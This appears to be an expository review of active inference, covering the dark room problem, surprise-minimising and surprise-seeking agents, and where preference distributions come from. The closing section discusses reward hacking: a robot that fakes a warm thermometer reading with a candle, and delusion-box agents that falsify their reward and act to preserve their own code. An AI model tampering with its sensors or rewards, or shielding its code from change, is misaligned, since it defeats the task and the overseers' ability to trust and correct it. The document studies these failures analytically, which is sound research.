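*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having the agent predict both its observations and its own actions with a single model. Its actions then become evidence about the world, including other agents that resemble it. The paper applies this to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Each copy earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator nothing. A copy that is 95% sure the other will do the same as itself expects 2.85 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. Without the payoffs, it would have no reason to choose cooperation, because "both cooperate" and "both defect" fit its predictions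 equally well.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that AIXI's way of choosing actions is equivalent to minimising expected free energy. They give each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected total reward, which makes the most rewarding action the least surprising. This applies the conversion formula to actions, so the rewards must be known before the probabilities can be calculated.

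### The dark room

It seems that an agent that only minimises surprise could easily do so by finding a dark, quiet room and staying there. Animals don't do this, and critics of active inference call the difficulty the dark room problem. *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Thornton, Friston and Clark, 2012) discusses it in a dialogue between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

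Thornton, the information theorist, presents a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often raw sensory data occur, an agent should go to the nearest dark room. If surprise depends on the agent's model, and the agent may have any model, then every behaviour is unsurprising under some model and the theory is true by definition.

Friston, the physicist, accepts that surprise depends on the model but denies that this is a problem. The theory concerns H(s|m), the average surprise of sensory signals s under the agent's model m, whereas a dark room lowers H(s), the entropy of the signals themselves. Creatures that expect a varied world find a dark room surprising and leave it, while cave animals stay because they expect darkness.

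This answer works only for some ways of using the model. Suppose a person spends a third of their life in the dark, mostly asleep, and divides the rest equally among 20 kinds of scene. If their model matches these frequencies, darkness has a probability of 1/3 and each kind of scene 1/30. Ordinary life has an average surprise of 2.63 nats and staying in the dark has only 1.10, so a person who maximised expected log probability would never get up. A person who tried to match the model's distribution would get up, because permanent darkness diverges from it by 1.10 nats and ordinary life doesn't diverge at all. A maximiser would also get up if the model covered whole days and gave a low probability to spending all of tomorrow in bed. But that probability is low only because the person usually gets up, so this is another self-fulfilling prediction.

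Thornton then imagines four robots that film football matches, each of which calculates surprise differently. A patch of pink appears in the corner of the picture. One robot assumes that images come from light falling on solid objects, so it moves around to sharpen the patch's edges and crashes into a barrier. Another expects images to consist of blobs, so the patch barely surprises it and it does nothing. The third expects fine texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The last understands football, recognises the patch as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

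Friston replies that evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. But the robot that does nothing has the least surprise of the four. A designer would reject it because it films badly, which is a different standard from low free energy. The philosopher Clark makes a related objection, that someone must first specify the robots' job and the period over which to average. Friston answers that the job is to keep free energy low over time. He concedes it is a truism that creatures in unsurprising states are often in those states, but holds that the theory explains how they manage this, particularly why they have to perceive.

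### Expectations that evidence cannot change

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, consider several reasons why someone might leave the room. One is hunger, but a person in an empty room can accurately predict that they will get hungrier and then die. Another is curiosity, since exploring now can improve predictions later. Sun and Firestone doubt that this kind of curiosity explains why people dance, give to charity or read poetry.

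Sun and Firestone accept that Friston's answer accounts for people leaving dark rooms, but compare it to an argument by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner held that rewards explain all behaviour, and said that people who talk to themselves with nobody listening are rewarding themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that such a reward can be used to explain any behaviour, so it explains nothing. Sun and Firestone see the same risk in the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger there. Either people don't make such predictions, or a theorist can invent one for any behaviour.

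They also ask why a thirsty person should drink rather than stop predicting that they will. One answer is that evidence can't change the prediction. But people do stop expecting to drink when they learn that the water is unsafe or that today is a religious fast.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply that people's predictions are biased towards good outcomes. The body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar during a famine, which is why people look for food. Whether a person acts on a prediction or revises it depends on its precision, the confidence that the brain gives it. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily have higher precision than bodily ones.

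In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone object that a prediction is optimistic only if the person wants it to come true. A hermit's optimistic prediction is a day of solitary meditation, while a sociable person's is a feast with friends. They add that people often hope their predictions are wrong. For example, someone who expects to drink too much tonight may warn friends and ask them to keep watch. If predictions were goals, the warning would lead the friends to encourage the drinking, because they would now expect it too.

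Van de Cruys and colleagues have a partial answer in precision, since the drinker's expectation might not be precise enough to cause action. But a person can be very confident that a stock market crash is coming and still do nothing to cause it. Each prediction would therefore need two separate numbers, one for how well the evidence supports it and another, its precision, for how strongly it drives action. The number for precision would then function much like a desire.

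Seth and colleagues (2020) rely instead on curiosity and the long-term benefits of exploration. Sun and Firestone respond that people replay favourite songs from which they have nothing left to learn, and that some terminally ill people take a last exciting trip.

Friston's answer defends active inference with preferences well, but it doesn't support the strongest reading. If a prisoner's model comes only from experience, then after 20 years in a dark cell it predicts darkness, and the prisoner should want to stay. If the prisoner still expects light and tries to escape, that expectation is a fixed prior, like the one about body temperature, and is therefore a preference distribution.

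Some supporters of active inference say nearly this. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* counts an inherited aversion to low blood sugar among the "prior beliefs" that determine what is surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* distinguishes active inference with preferences from active inference without them, and says that expected free energy, which contains preferences, solves the dark room problem. But the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats the objection in his most recent book, and *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a book review, again answers that surprise is always relative to a model.

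### SMiRL: a reward for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested an agent that comes close to the strongest reading. They point out that many active inference programs encode the task's reward in a fixed prior. Their method, surprise minimising reinforcement learning, instead estimates a distribution from the states that the agent itself has visited. It works as follows:

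1. The agent starts an episode with no record of earlier states.
2. It chooses an action based on the current state, the distribution it has estimated so far and the time step.
3. It receives a reward of log p(s) for the new state s, where p is the estimated distribution.
4. It adds s to its record and estimates p again.
5. After a batch of episodes, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

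In Tetris, for example, p gives each of the board's 40 squares a separate probability of being full. If a square has been full 10% of the time, finding it full lowers the reward by 2.30, and finding it empty lowers it by only 0.11. The agent needs p as an input because the reward for a state depends on what the agent has seen before. It can also plan to change p by accepting unfamiliar states now to reach a place where later states will be familiar. In a simulated haunted house, agents with an added bonus for exploring learned to search for the door to a safe room, although searching took them through surprising states.

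After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and never lost, as did an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. In the shooting game Doom, the agents learned to dodge fireballs. Simulated humanoid robots learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff and to keep their balance on a pedestal while boxes hit them. They also learned to jump forward on a treadmill, but they learned to walk well only when given a bonus for novelty.

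Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL agents with agents trained by two novelty-seeking methods, which reward unfamiliar states. In Tetris, the novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied piles of blocks instead of clearing rows. In the humanoid tasks, they jumped off the cliff and the pedestal and rolled around on the treadmill. The two approaches can be combined because SMiRL measures surprise relative to the current episode, while the novelty-seeking methods measure it relative to all past experience. A novelty bonus can therefore help an agent discover better ways to reduce surprise within an episode.

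Whether SMiRL produces skilful behaviour depends on the environment. Berseth and colleagues estimated the entropy of the states that different agents visited, with these results for three of their own tasks and three Atari games:

| | Novelty-seeking | Random actions | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 18.6 | 17.1 | 5.2 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −4.7 | −5.9 | −13.2 |
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | 19.6 | 19.9 | −23.4 |
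| *Gravitar* | 198.6 | 167.8 | 141.3 |
| *Berzerk* | 197.2 | 180.0 | 177.1 |
| *RiverRaid* | 264.4 | 269.1 | 274.9 |

Figures from different games aren't comparable, and those for continuous states can be negative. In *Tetris* and *Doom*, blocks and enemies keep arriving whatever the agent does, so it has to act skilfully to keep its surroundings predictable. Berseth and colleagues chose unstable environments for this reason and warn that an agent may find a trivial solution in static ones. In *Berzerk*, random actions kept the game almost as predictable as SMiRL did, so skill could add little. In *RiverRaid*, SMiRL didn't even reduce entropy.

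Berseth and colleagues' agents found trivial solutions in the unstable games too. In Doom, they learned to end the episode as soon as possible because this returned them to a familiar starting scene. In Tetris, they could lose quickly by stacking every piece in one tower. The researchers prevented this by making the Doom agents invulnerable during training and by clearing the Tetris board after a loss without ending the episode. The humanoids still fell less often at the cliff and on the pedestal when every episode had a fixed length, so those results don't depend on being able to finish early. But the Doom and Tetris agents learned to play well only after the researchers had stopped them from ending episodes to escape surprise.

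Designers can also give SMiRL a goal directly. Berseth and colleagues put a checkerboard pattern into the Tetris agent's initial record, and the agent arranged its pieces to resemble the pattern. A record of states chosen by designers is a preference distribution, so this version of SMiRL belongs to the weakest reading. Berseth and colleagues also note that adding or removing a sensor changes what surprises the agent, and they suggest using this to specify tasks without writing a reward.

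### Agents that seek surprise

Another group of researchers gave agents the opposite goal. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, defined an agent that needs no reward or teacher and tries only to explore its world as well as possible. Like AIXI, it considers many possible environments. Each environment ν has a weight w(ν), the agent's confidence that ν is the real one, and gives an observation e a probability ν(e). The agent's prediction for e is the weighted average

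ξ(e) = Σ w(ν)ν(e).

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compares three versions of this agent. Each replaces the reward with a utility calculated from the agent's own predictions or beliefs and keeps everything else the same. For a history h of actions and observations, one version uses −ξ(h) and another uses −log ξ(h), so both prefer histories to which their own model assigns low probability. The third uses information gain, which is the fall in the entropy of the weights w(ν) when an observation arrives.

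Like the matching robot with its unreliable heater, the first two versions gain as much from noise as from observations that they can learn from. Suppose an agent can look at one of three screens each day. One is always blank, and another shows the result of a fresh coin toss. The third always shows the same picture, which the agent thinks is equally likely to be a cat or a dog until it has looked. The figures, in nats, are:

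| | Blank | Coin | Picture, first look | Picture, later looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

An agent with utility −log ξ might look at the picture once, but afterwards it watches the coin forever and learns nothing. An agent that seeks information looks at the picture once and then has no reason to prefer any screen. Its expected information gain is the average KL divergence from each environment's prediction to ξ, weighted by w(ν). For the coin this is zero, because every environment the agent considers possible gives the coin the same probabilities. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-seeking agent and showed that it doesn't treat noise as information.

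Aslanides and colleagues observed agents being drawn to noise in a simulated 10-by-10 maze. One square was a dispenser that paid a reward 75% of the time. In one experiment, the agents only had to learn where the dispenser was. Once they found it, its random payouts were the only thing they couldn't predict. The two surprise-seeking agents stayed there, so an observer might have thought they wanted the reward. The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. When the agents also had to learn the layout of the maze, the information-seeking agent explored considerably more than the others. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it and had explored more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

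### One model, opposite goals

An agent's goal depends on its rule for using the probabilities as well as on the probabilities themselves. All three agents make the same forecasts for the three screens, but the one that minimises surprise chooses the blank screen, the one that seeks surprise ends up watching the coin, and the one that seeks information starts with the picture. Berseth and colleagues' rule and the −log ξ rule differ mainly by a minus sign, and an agent could not work out which sign to use by learning more about the screens.

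Evolution could favour avoiding surprise or seeking information, depending on the surroundings. A defender of the strongest reading could say that only creatures that avoid surprise survive, but avoiding surprise is different from staying alive, as the Doom agents showed when they learned to end their episodes early. Seeking information can also keep an agent out of danger. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids traps it couldn't escape, which makes sense because it would have little left to learn inside one. Whichever rule evolution favoured, the animal would have it in addition to its model.

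## Where the preferences come from

In most simulated agents, a designer chooses the preference distribution. Torresan and colleagues note that researchers who test active inference agents in environments built for reinforcement learning commonly treat the reward signal as the observation the agent prefers. They add that the choice of preferences, and its effect on what the agent learns, has received hardly any attention. A theory meant to explain animals, or to do without rewards, needs another source of preferences.

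### Learning preferences by counting

The agents that fetched the frisbee had fixed preferences, but Sajid and colleagues let other agents learn their preferences from experience. Such an agent keeps a count for each outcome and adds to it whenever the outcome occurs. The preference probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total count. Statisticians call these Dirichlet counts, after a distribution that describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The larger the counts, the less a new observation changes the probabilities.

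On the frozen lake, positive, neutral and negative scores each started with a count of 1, and so with a preference probability of 1/3. If the agent falls into the hole in each of its first five episodes, and each fall adds 1 to the count for a negative score, that count rises to 6 while the count for a positive score stays at 1. The agent then prefers the hole to the frisbee by ln 6, or 1.79 nats.

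Sajid and colleagues introduced this kind of learning in stages. They first ran 15 simulations of agents that had no preferences and learned only which observations go with which squares. These agents explored efficiently, never revisiting a square on their first trip. The next agents learned preferences but nothing new about the lake. In ten runs, they came across the hole first, kept falling into it and came to seek it. In another ten, they kept finding the frisbee and came to seek that instead. In a final ten runs, the agents learned about the lake and their preferences together. Every square attracted them at first, because they could learn something from each, but after five trials they went straight to the hole.

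The preferences also depended on the time step. A hole-seeking agent preferred safe squares for the first three steps and the hole at the fourth, which is accidental goal shaping along a route to the hole.

Sajid and colleagues describe the agent as observing its own behaviour and concluding, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". But the agent's preferences were flat when it first fell into a hole, so the fall didn't express a preference and was not evidence that the agent liked holes.

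They still count the hole-seeking agents as successful. They accept that someone who specified a reward wouldn't want an agent to develop other motives, but they take the ultimate goal under active inference to be persisting over time as a coherent kind of agent. In their view, an agent achieves this if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and keeps to it. They also argue that an agent learns to prefer outcomes it can achieve, and that these outcomes therefore support its viability in that environment.

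This defence doesn't work because the frozen lake makes persistence too easy. Each new episode returns the agent to the start even if it fell into a hole, whereas an animal that fell through the ice might die. The standard also can't favour one preference over another, because agents that seek frisbees and agents that seek holes meet it equally well.

### How much depends on luck

A simpler agent shows how far chance can determine the preferences an agent learns this way. Suppose every episode ends either in the hole or with the frisbee. Each outcome starts with a count of 1, which rises by 1 whenever that outcome occurs, and the agent chooses between the two in proportion to their counts. This process is called Pólya's urn, after a model in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn that starts with one black ball and one white ball, and returns it with another of the same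 colour.

Consider a particular sequence of n episodes, k of which end in the hole. The total count is 2 before the first episode, 3 before the second and n + 1 before the last. The hole's count is 1 the first time the agent chooses it, 2 the second time, and so on up to k, and the same applies to the frisbee. Whatever the order, the probability of the sequence is therefore

k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!.

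There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) sequences with k falls. Multiplying the two expressions gives 1/(n + 1), which doesn't depend on k. After 100 episodes, the agent is as likely to have fallen in 3 times as 50 or 97 times. In the long run, the share of episodes that end in the hole settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two agents with the same design will have long-run shares that differ by a third on average.

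A greedy agent always chooses the outcome with the higher count and flips a coin if there is a tie. The counts start tied, so the coin decides the first episode. The winning outcome then has a count of 2 against 1, so the agent chooses it in every later episode. In a large group of such agents, about half would always seek holes.

The starting counts and the number of counts each episode adds also matter. An agent that counted every step it spent in the hole might add ten per episode.

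| Starting counts | Counts added per episode | Rule for choosing | Chance that one outcome ends up with over 90% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1 | In proportion | Under 0.001% |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | In proportion | 20% |
| 1 and 1 | 10 | In proportion | 81% |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | Greedy | 100% |

The designer sets these numbers, so even an agent that learns its own preferences depends on the designer for how strong and lasting they are. The designer can also make the starting counts unequal. If the frisbee starts with a count of 9 and the hole with 1, an agent that chooses in proportion to the counts will fetch the frisbee in 90% of episodes on average. The designer has then built in a preference for frisbees, and the agent's early experience only adds chance variation.

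### Pepper

*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) extends the counting method to agents that see images. In the first stage of its method, Pepper, a neural network learns a generative model from the experience of an agent that moves at random. In the second stage, the network is frozen and only the preferences can change. The agent chooses actions by expected free energy, and after each episode it adds what it experienced to its preference counts, which then guide the next episode. It can learn preferences over hidden states or over the reward signal, which it treats as just another observation.

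They tested Pepper on larger frozen lakes, 16 squares by 16, with no reward for reaching the goal and, in some conditions, a map that kept changing. They measured exploration by how far an agent's route in one episode strayed from the nearest point on its route in another. When the map stayed the same, agents that learned preferences over hidden states settled in a small part of the lake and became steadily more certain that they preferred it. These agents explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, their routes became repetitive again, and they headed directly for one of two locations whatever the map looked like.

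Changing the map therefore prevented the early lock-in we would expect from the urn, but only up to a point. Preference learning wasn't the only reason for the exploration. Agents that used expected free energy without learning preferences also explored more as the map became less stable, because they had more uncertainty to resolve.

The agents often came to prefer whatever was common. Agents that learned preferences over the reward signal mostly built up counts for neutral tiles, which covered much of the map, although some preferred a sub-goal tile. In a second test, the agents moved around a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and a floor of red and green tiles. They developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there.

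This comes close to testing the strongest reading of the proposal, that an agent's predictions are its goal. Nobody marked any outcome as preferred, and the agents ended up facing the wall, much as critics of active inference would expect an agent to stay in a dark room. But the agents kept their preferences in a set of counts separate from the model's predictions, and the researchers supplied the rule that familiar things are preferable. SMiRL agents follow a similar rule, but they start each episode with an empty record, so an unlucky episode can't permanently set their goals.

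Sajid, Tigas and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the designer, because defining what counts as rewarding is the designer's only clear way to tell an agent what to do. They advise against using the method for autonomous vehicles, or anywhere else people need that control, unless someone first supervises the agent until it has precise preferences.

### Learning from chosen examples

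One form of supervision has the agent learn from someone who already behaves well. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) points out that several active inference programs use the final goal as the preference at every time step, although an agent often needs different preferences for the near and distant future. In the mountain-car problem, for example, the car has to move away from the goal before it can reach it.

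Their agent learns its preference distribution from an expert's demonstrations, and the distribution depends on the agent's current observation. The reward for each step is the log preference of the next observation plus a bonus for information. Standard reinforcement learning methods can maximise the total. In their experiments, this worked about as well as established inverse reinforcement learning methods, which infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour.

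Learning from demonstrations makes an agent's preferences depend much less on luck. An agent that watches an expert fetch the frisbee won't come to want holes because of an early fall. But a record of what an expert observes includes the means and side effects of the expert's actions as well as the goals. Suppose every demonstration in the hut shows someone lighting the stove, with smoke appearing before the room gets warm. A distribution fitted to these observations will give high probability to smoke as well as warmth, so an agent with an electric heater will count the lack of smoke as a reason not to use it. Demonstrations also don't explain where the expert's own preferences came from.

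*Beyond Rewards and Values*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a general theory of intelligence based on examples, called Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI). An ACI agent applies Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to simpler explanations, to its own possible policies, whereas AIXI applies it to possible environments. The agent gives each policy a probability based on its record of perceptions and actions, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and acts on it. There is no reward, but the record has to consist of "right" behaviour.

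The post's example is a machine that makes paperclips. A person first operates a robot that makes paperclips, buys materials, gathers energy and obeys the law. The agent learns all of this together, so it doesn't treat obeying the law as just a means to more paperclips. It then works alone for a time. Afterwards, people review its actions and keep only the right ones as further examples.

The paper gives two reasons why these reviews are necessary. First, the agent may have learned to avoid punishment rather than to obey the law, and nobody can tell which until it is clever enough to escape the police. Second, the agent may change the world so much that no example applies. If it invents tiny machines that make paperclips faster but transform human life, there may be no settled answer about what it should do next.

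A commenter objected that an agent that always looks back at examples has no ethics of its own, because it relies on a caretaker to decide what to teach it, when and how. If the caretaker is another AI, something must have taught that AI, and so on without end. The author replied that natural or artificial selection chooses the examples by filtering out behaviour that fails, and that AIXI also depends on something outside itself to assign its rewards.

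This reply does stop the regress, but selection then takes the place of a reward function. People who keep some of the paperclip machine's actions and discard others are judging outcomes, and their judgements shape the agent's policies. For living things, the author claims that everything an individual and its ancestors did must have been right in their environments, because otherwise the individual wouldn't exist. That is too strong, because a mistake doesn't always stop someone from having children. Someone's great-grandmother may have eaten poisonous berries and recovered.

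### Evolution and the needs of the body

Selection can nonetheless explain why agents prefer outcomes that keep them alive, which counting can't. Suppose that in a large group of the greedy agents on the lake, half seek holes and half seek frisbees, and that each visit to a hole is fatal with probability 0.1. After 20 episodes, only 12% of the hole-seekers are still alive, so frisbee-seekers make up 89% of the survivors. None of the agents has learned to avoid danger, though an observer might think they had.

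If the counts disappear when an agent dies, the next generation starts evenly divided again. But if offspring inherit their parents' starting counts with small variations, agents that start with a slight bias towards the frisbee will leave more descendants, and the bias can grow over many generations. Evolution can produce starting counts like 9 and 1 this way, without a designer.

The descendants would have the same starting counts even if they were born beside a lake with ten holes and no frisbee, so a preference of this kind is not a forecast. It is also only loosely tied to the agent's own good, because selection depends on how many offspring the agent leaves. Evolution is the most convincing natural source of a preference distribution, but it supports the weakest reading of the proposal, which keeps the goal separate from the forecast.

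*Beyond Rewards and Values* argues that the two need not be separate. In the comments, the author considers a person whose body is much hotter than expected. The usual account gives the expected temperature high precision, and the author would add a prediction about action. The person's ancestors always acted to keep their temperature steady, so the person predicts doing the same and acts to make the prediction true. But a sick person may know from experience that they usually neglect a fever. If they still try to cool down, the inherited prediction is a fixed prior, and therefore a preference distribution.

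An animal has several bodily needs at once, so evolution also has to give it a way to decide which comes first. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) compares two such mechanisms in active inference agents. One increases the precision of the signals about a need, which affects the evidence the agent receives and how it uses that evidence in planning. The other gives the need more weight in the preference distribution, which changes what the agent seeks.

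Reweighting the preferences also affected what the agents learned about their own bodies, although preferences don't appear in the learning rule. An agent that concentrates on relieving one need goes through a narrower range of bodily states, so its beliefs about the states it rarely enters change little. A preference can therefore shape the model by determining what the agent experiences, just as experience shaped the preferences of the hole-seeking agents.

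Reweighting seemed to make agents concentrate too much on a single need, which helped when they were failing but did harm when they weren't. Tests in other environment layouts didn't reproduce this pattern, so it may not be general. For the origin of preferences, it matters more that both mechanisms can lead to equal survival. When they do, natural selection doesn't favour one over the other. So the fact that an animal evolved to regulate its body doesn't show that it does so by changing its preferences. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* suggests measuring the animal's uncertainty, its distance from physiological limits and the range of states it experiences alongside its behaviour.

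### The states a system tends to occupy

Friston's free energy principle is a more general proposal, under which a system's preferences follow from the kind of thing it is. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) write that one can interpret anything that reaches a certain kind of steady state as performing an elementary form of Bayesian inference. They refer to the "goal states encoded by the steady-state density", the long-run probability of each state. If this is right, a creature's preferences are the states it is usually in.

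The argument begins with how such a system moves. Let p*(x) be the steady-state probability of state x, and let f(x) be the system's average motion when it is in that state. Then

f(x) = (Γ − Q) ∇ ln p*(x).

The gradient ∇ ln p* points in the direction in which log probability rises fastest. Γ is the strength of the random disturbances. The term containing Γ moves the system towards more probable states, and the term containing Q moves it around loops of constant probability.

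A marble in a bowl of thick oil shows what this means. Suppose that small random knocks push the marble around. They move it up the sides and the slope brings it back, so it spends most of its time near the bottom. If h(x) is the height of the bowl at position x and T is the strength of the knocks, then

p*(x) ∝ exp(−h(x)/T).

This is the formula that converts utilities into probabilities, with −h as the utility and 1/T as β. In this sense the marble "prefers" the bottom of the bowl, and harder knocks weaken its preference even though the bowl hasn't changed. The formula describes the marble correctly, but gravity and the shape of the bowl explain why it goes to the bottom.

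### The technical dispute

Friston also argues that such systems have beliefs. He divides the world into a system's internal states, the external states and a boundary between them, known as a Markov blanket. The boundary contains sensory states, which the outside world affects, and active states, through which the system affects the outside world. In a bacterium, these might be the cell surface and the filaments beneath it. Given the boundary's states, the internal states provide no further information about the external states. But for each state of the boundary, there is an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Friston treats the average internal state as encoding that distribution, as if it were a belief about the external states.

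Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examine an early version of this argument in Friston's 2013 paper *Life as we know it*. They point out that Friston's papers define the boundary in two ways. One definition limits which parts of the system can directly influence which others, and the second requires the inside and outside to be statistically independent given the boundary. They construct systems with four variables that meet one definition but not the other.

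Biehl and colleagues also disprove the central lemma of the 2013 paper. According to the lemma, a system's internal states encode a belief about the world outside it, and the system moves so as to reduce the free energy of that belief. They give counterexamples in which no suitable belief exists. Even when one exists, it can be very different from the correct one. The original proof goes from the KL divergence between the two beliefs having a slope of zero to the divergence being at its minimum, and therefore zero. But if the slope is zero everywhere, the divergence is only constant, and Biehl and colleagues show that there is no limit to how large it can be.

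In their reply, Friston, Da Costa and Parr accept some of these observations but deny that any of them undermines the principle. They concede that the early papers failed to state a necessary condition, and limit the principle to systems that satisfy both definitions of the boundary. They argue that the size of the divergence doesn't matter if it is roughly constant, because the system's motion depends only on slopes, but they admit that nothing guarantees that it is constant. One can instead stipulate that the internal states encode exactly the correct belief, but then nobody can specify the form of that belief. They conclude that one can always read such a system as approximating Bayesian inference, which is a weaker claim than that it minimises free energy.

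Later versions of the theory attribute the belief to the most probable internal state given the boundary. Although their counterexamples don't apply to these versions, Biehl and colleagues observe that this most probable state depends only on the boundary, so it is unclear what the system's actual internal state contributes. *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022) argues that a later critique by Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley misinterprets how surprise and free energy are related.

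Biehl and colleagues stress that their critique does not apply to agents designed to minimise free energy, such as those on the frozen lake. The critique also weakens Friston's account of preferences less than it weakens his account of beliefs. The formula for a system's motion depends on assumptions about the random disturbances, but when those assumptions hold, the system does tend to move towards its more probable states. Treating this tendency as a preference is still a problem, because too many things have it.

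### Would a stone qualify?

Friston, Da Costa and Parr write informally that anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its own existence. That would include a stone, which has a surface separating its inside from its outside and spends nearly all its time in one piece. On this account, the stone seems to prefer being in one piece, just as a person prefers a body temperature of 37°C.

A defender can answer that the principle concerns nonequilibrium steady states, in which something keeps circulating, as blood and breath do in an animal. This excludes the marble, and probably the stone, but not a whirlpool or a candle flame, which last only as long as water or wax keeps flowing through them. The defender could accept these cases too and say that the principle is only a way of describing things, but a description that fits whirlpools and people equally well can't explain why people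 have goals.

The account also gives the wrong answers about people. Someone with chronic pain may be in pain on most days, so pain is one of their characteristic states, even though they would do a great deal to be rid of it. Every animal also eventually dies and stays dead, so its true steady state is death. The account gives a preference for living only if we restrict it to the animal's lifetime. Evolution gives a reason for that restriction, since dead animals don't reproduce, but the steady state itself provides none.

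When researchers apply the theory, they usually work in the other direction. Friston, Da Costa and Parr explain that one can write down a generative model whose priors define the desired steady state, then build a system that settles into that state. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, do this for a small arcade game with a ball and a paddle. They call the principle's account of self-organisation "somewhat tautological", but say one can put it to practical use by specifying the preferred states as priors.

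The agent builds its model from scratch, adding to the model whenever it observes something it can't yet explain. Rewards mark the states that the agent should keep returning to, and punishments mark those it should never enter. The procedure keeps sequences of states that form closed loops through the rewarded states and avoid the punished ones. The agent chooses its actions by working backwards from the rewarded states to find the shortest path from its current state. It ends up with characteristic states that it keeps returning to, but the game's rewards and punishments determined which states those are.

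## What the preferences are about

In the hut example, the preference distribution ranges over thermometer readings, so the robot's 0.9 is a preference for the thermometer to read warm. So far this has worked as well as a preference for a warm hut, because the robot could change the reading only by heating or cooling the room.

### Wanting a reading

Suppose the robot also has a candle. If it holds the candle under the thermometer, the thermometer always reads warm and the hut stays cold. This policy has an expected free energy of 0.11 nats, compared with 0.17 for lighting the stove, so the robot uses the candle. The furnace that never fails also scores 0.11, because it makes the same reading certain, so the robot has no reason to prefer it to the candle.

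The information bonus counts against the candle, since a thermometer that always reads warm can't show whether a fire is burning. Lighting the stove brings 0.38 nats of information and the candle brings none, but the candle leads by 0.44 in pragmatic value, so the robot still chooses it. If the preference for warm were only 0.7, that lead would shrink to 0.17 and the robot would light the stove. A stronger preference for warmth therefore makes the robot in this example more likely to fake a warm reading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the related point that an agent has some reason to keep its reward sensor informative if it also plans with that sensor, but not if it plans with a separate one.

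Such behaviour is usually called wireheading. According to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), the word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study wireheading with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the world's real output, and the agent observes the result. At first the program changes nothing. Ring and Orseau ask which of four ideal agents, all modelled on AIXI, would rewrite the program.

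An agent that seeks reward uses the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1. If it could earn 0.5 on average without the box, it starts using the box by the time it is two-thirds confident that the box exists. The second agent has a goal defined by its observations and gains more the sooner it reaches that goal, so it uses the box to show itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If faking success takes three steps and achieving it takes ten, the agent will use the box at any confidence above 1 in 128. The third agent earns 1 for every correct prediction, so it programs the box to show something perfectly predictable, which it can do anywhere without looking for a dark room.

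Only the fourth agent, which seeks surprise, doesn't keep using the box. It wrote the box's program, so the output can't teach it anything about the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But they treat each possible environment as a deterministic program. If the box could produce truly random output, the agent could get stuck there, as the surprise-seeking agents did at the dispenser with random payouts.

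An agent that fakes its reward can still affect the world. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can alter the agent's code, the reward-seeking agent acts as if its only aim were to preserve that code, because losing it is the only remaining threat to its reward.

### Wanting a state of the world

The obvious remedy is to define preferences over hidden states. The only hidden state in the robot's model is whether a fire is burning, and a robot that wanted a fire would burn wood on sunny days too. To want a warm hut rather than a warm reading, the robot needs a second hidden state for the hut's actual temperature. Its model then predicts that the candle will change the reading, but that the hut will be warm with a probability of only 0.3. If the target probability of a warm hut is 0.9, the risk is 1.03 nats for the candle and 0.04 for the stove, so the robot lights the stove.

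This works only if the model can represent the tampering. Suppose the model has no variable for candles and that a fire, once lit, burns for days. A visitor leaves a candle under the thermometer. Each warm reading is five times as probable with a fire as without one, so after three warm readings the robot's probability of a fire rises from 0.125 to 0.95. If it then learns to associate candles with fires, it will light candles to have a fire.

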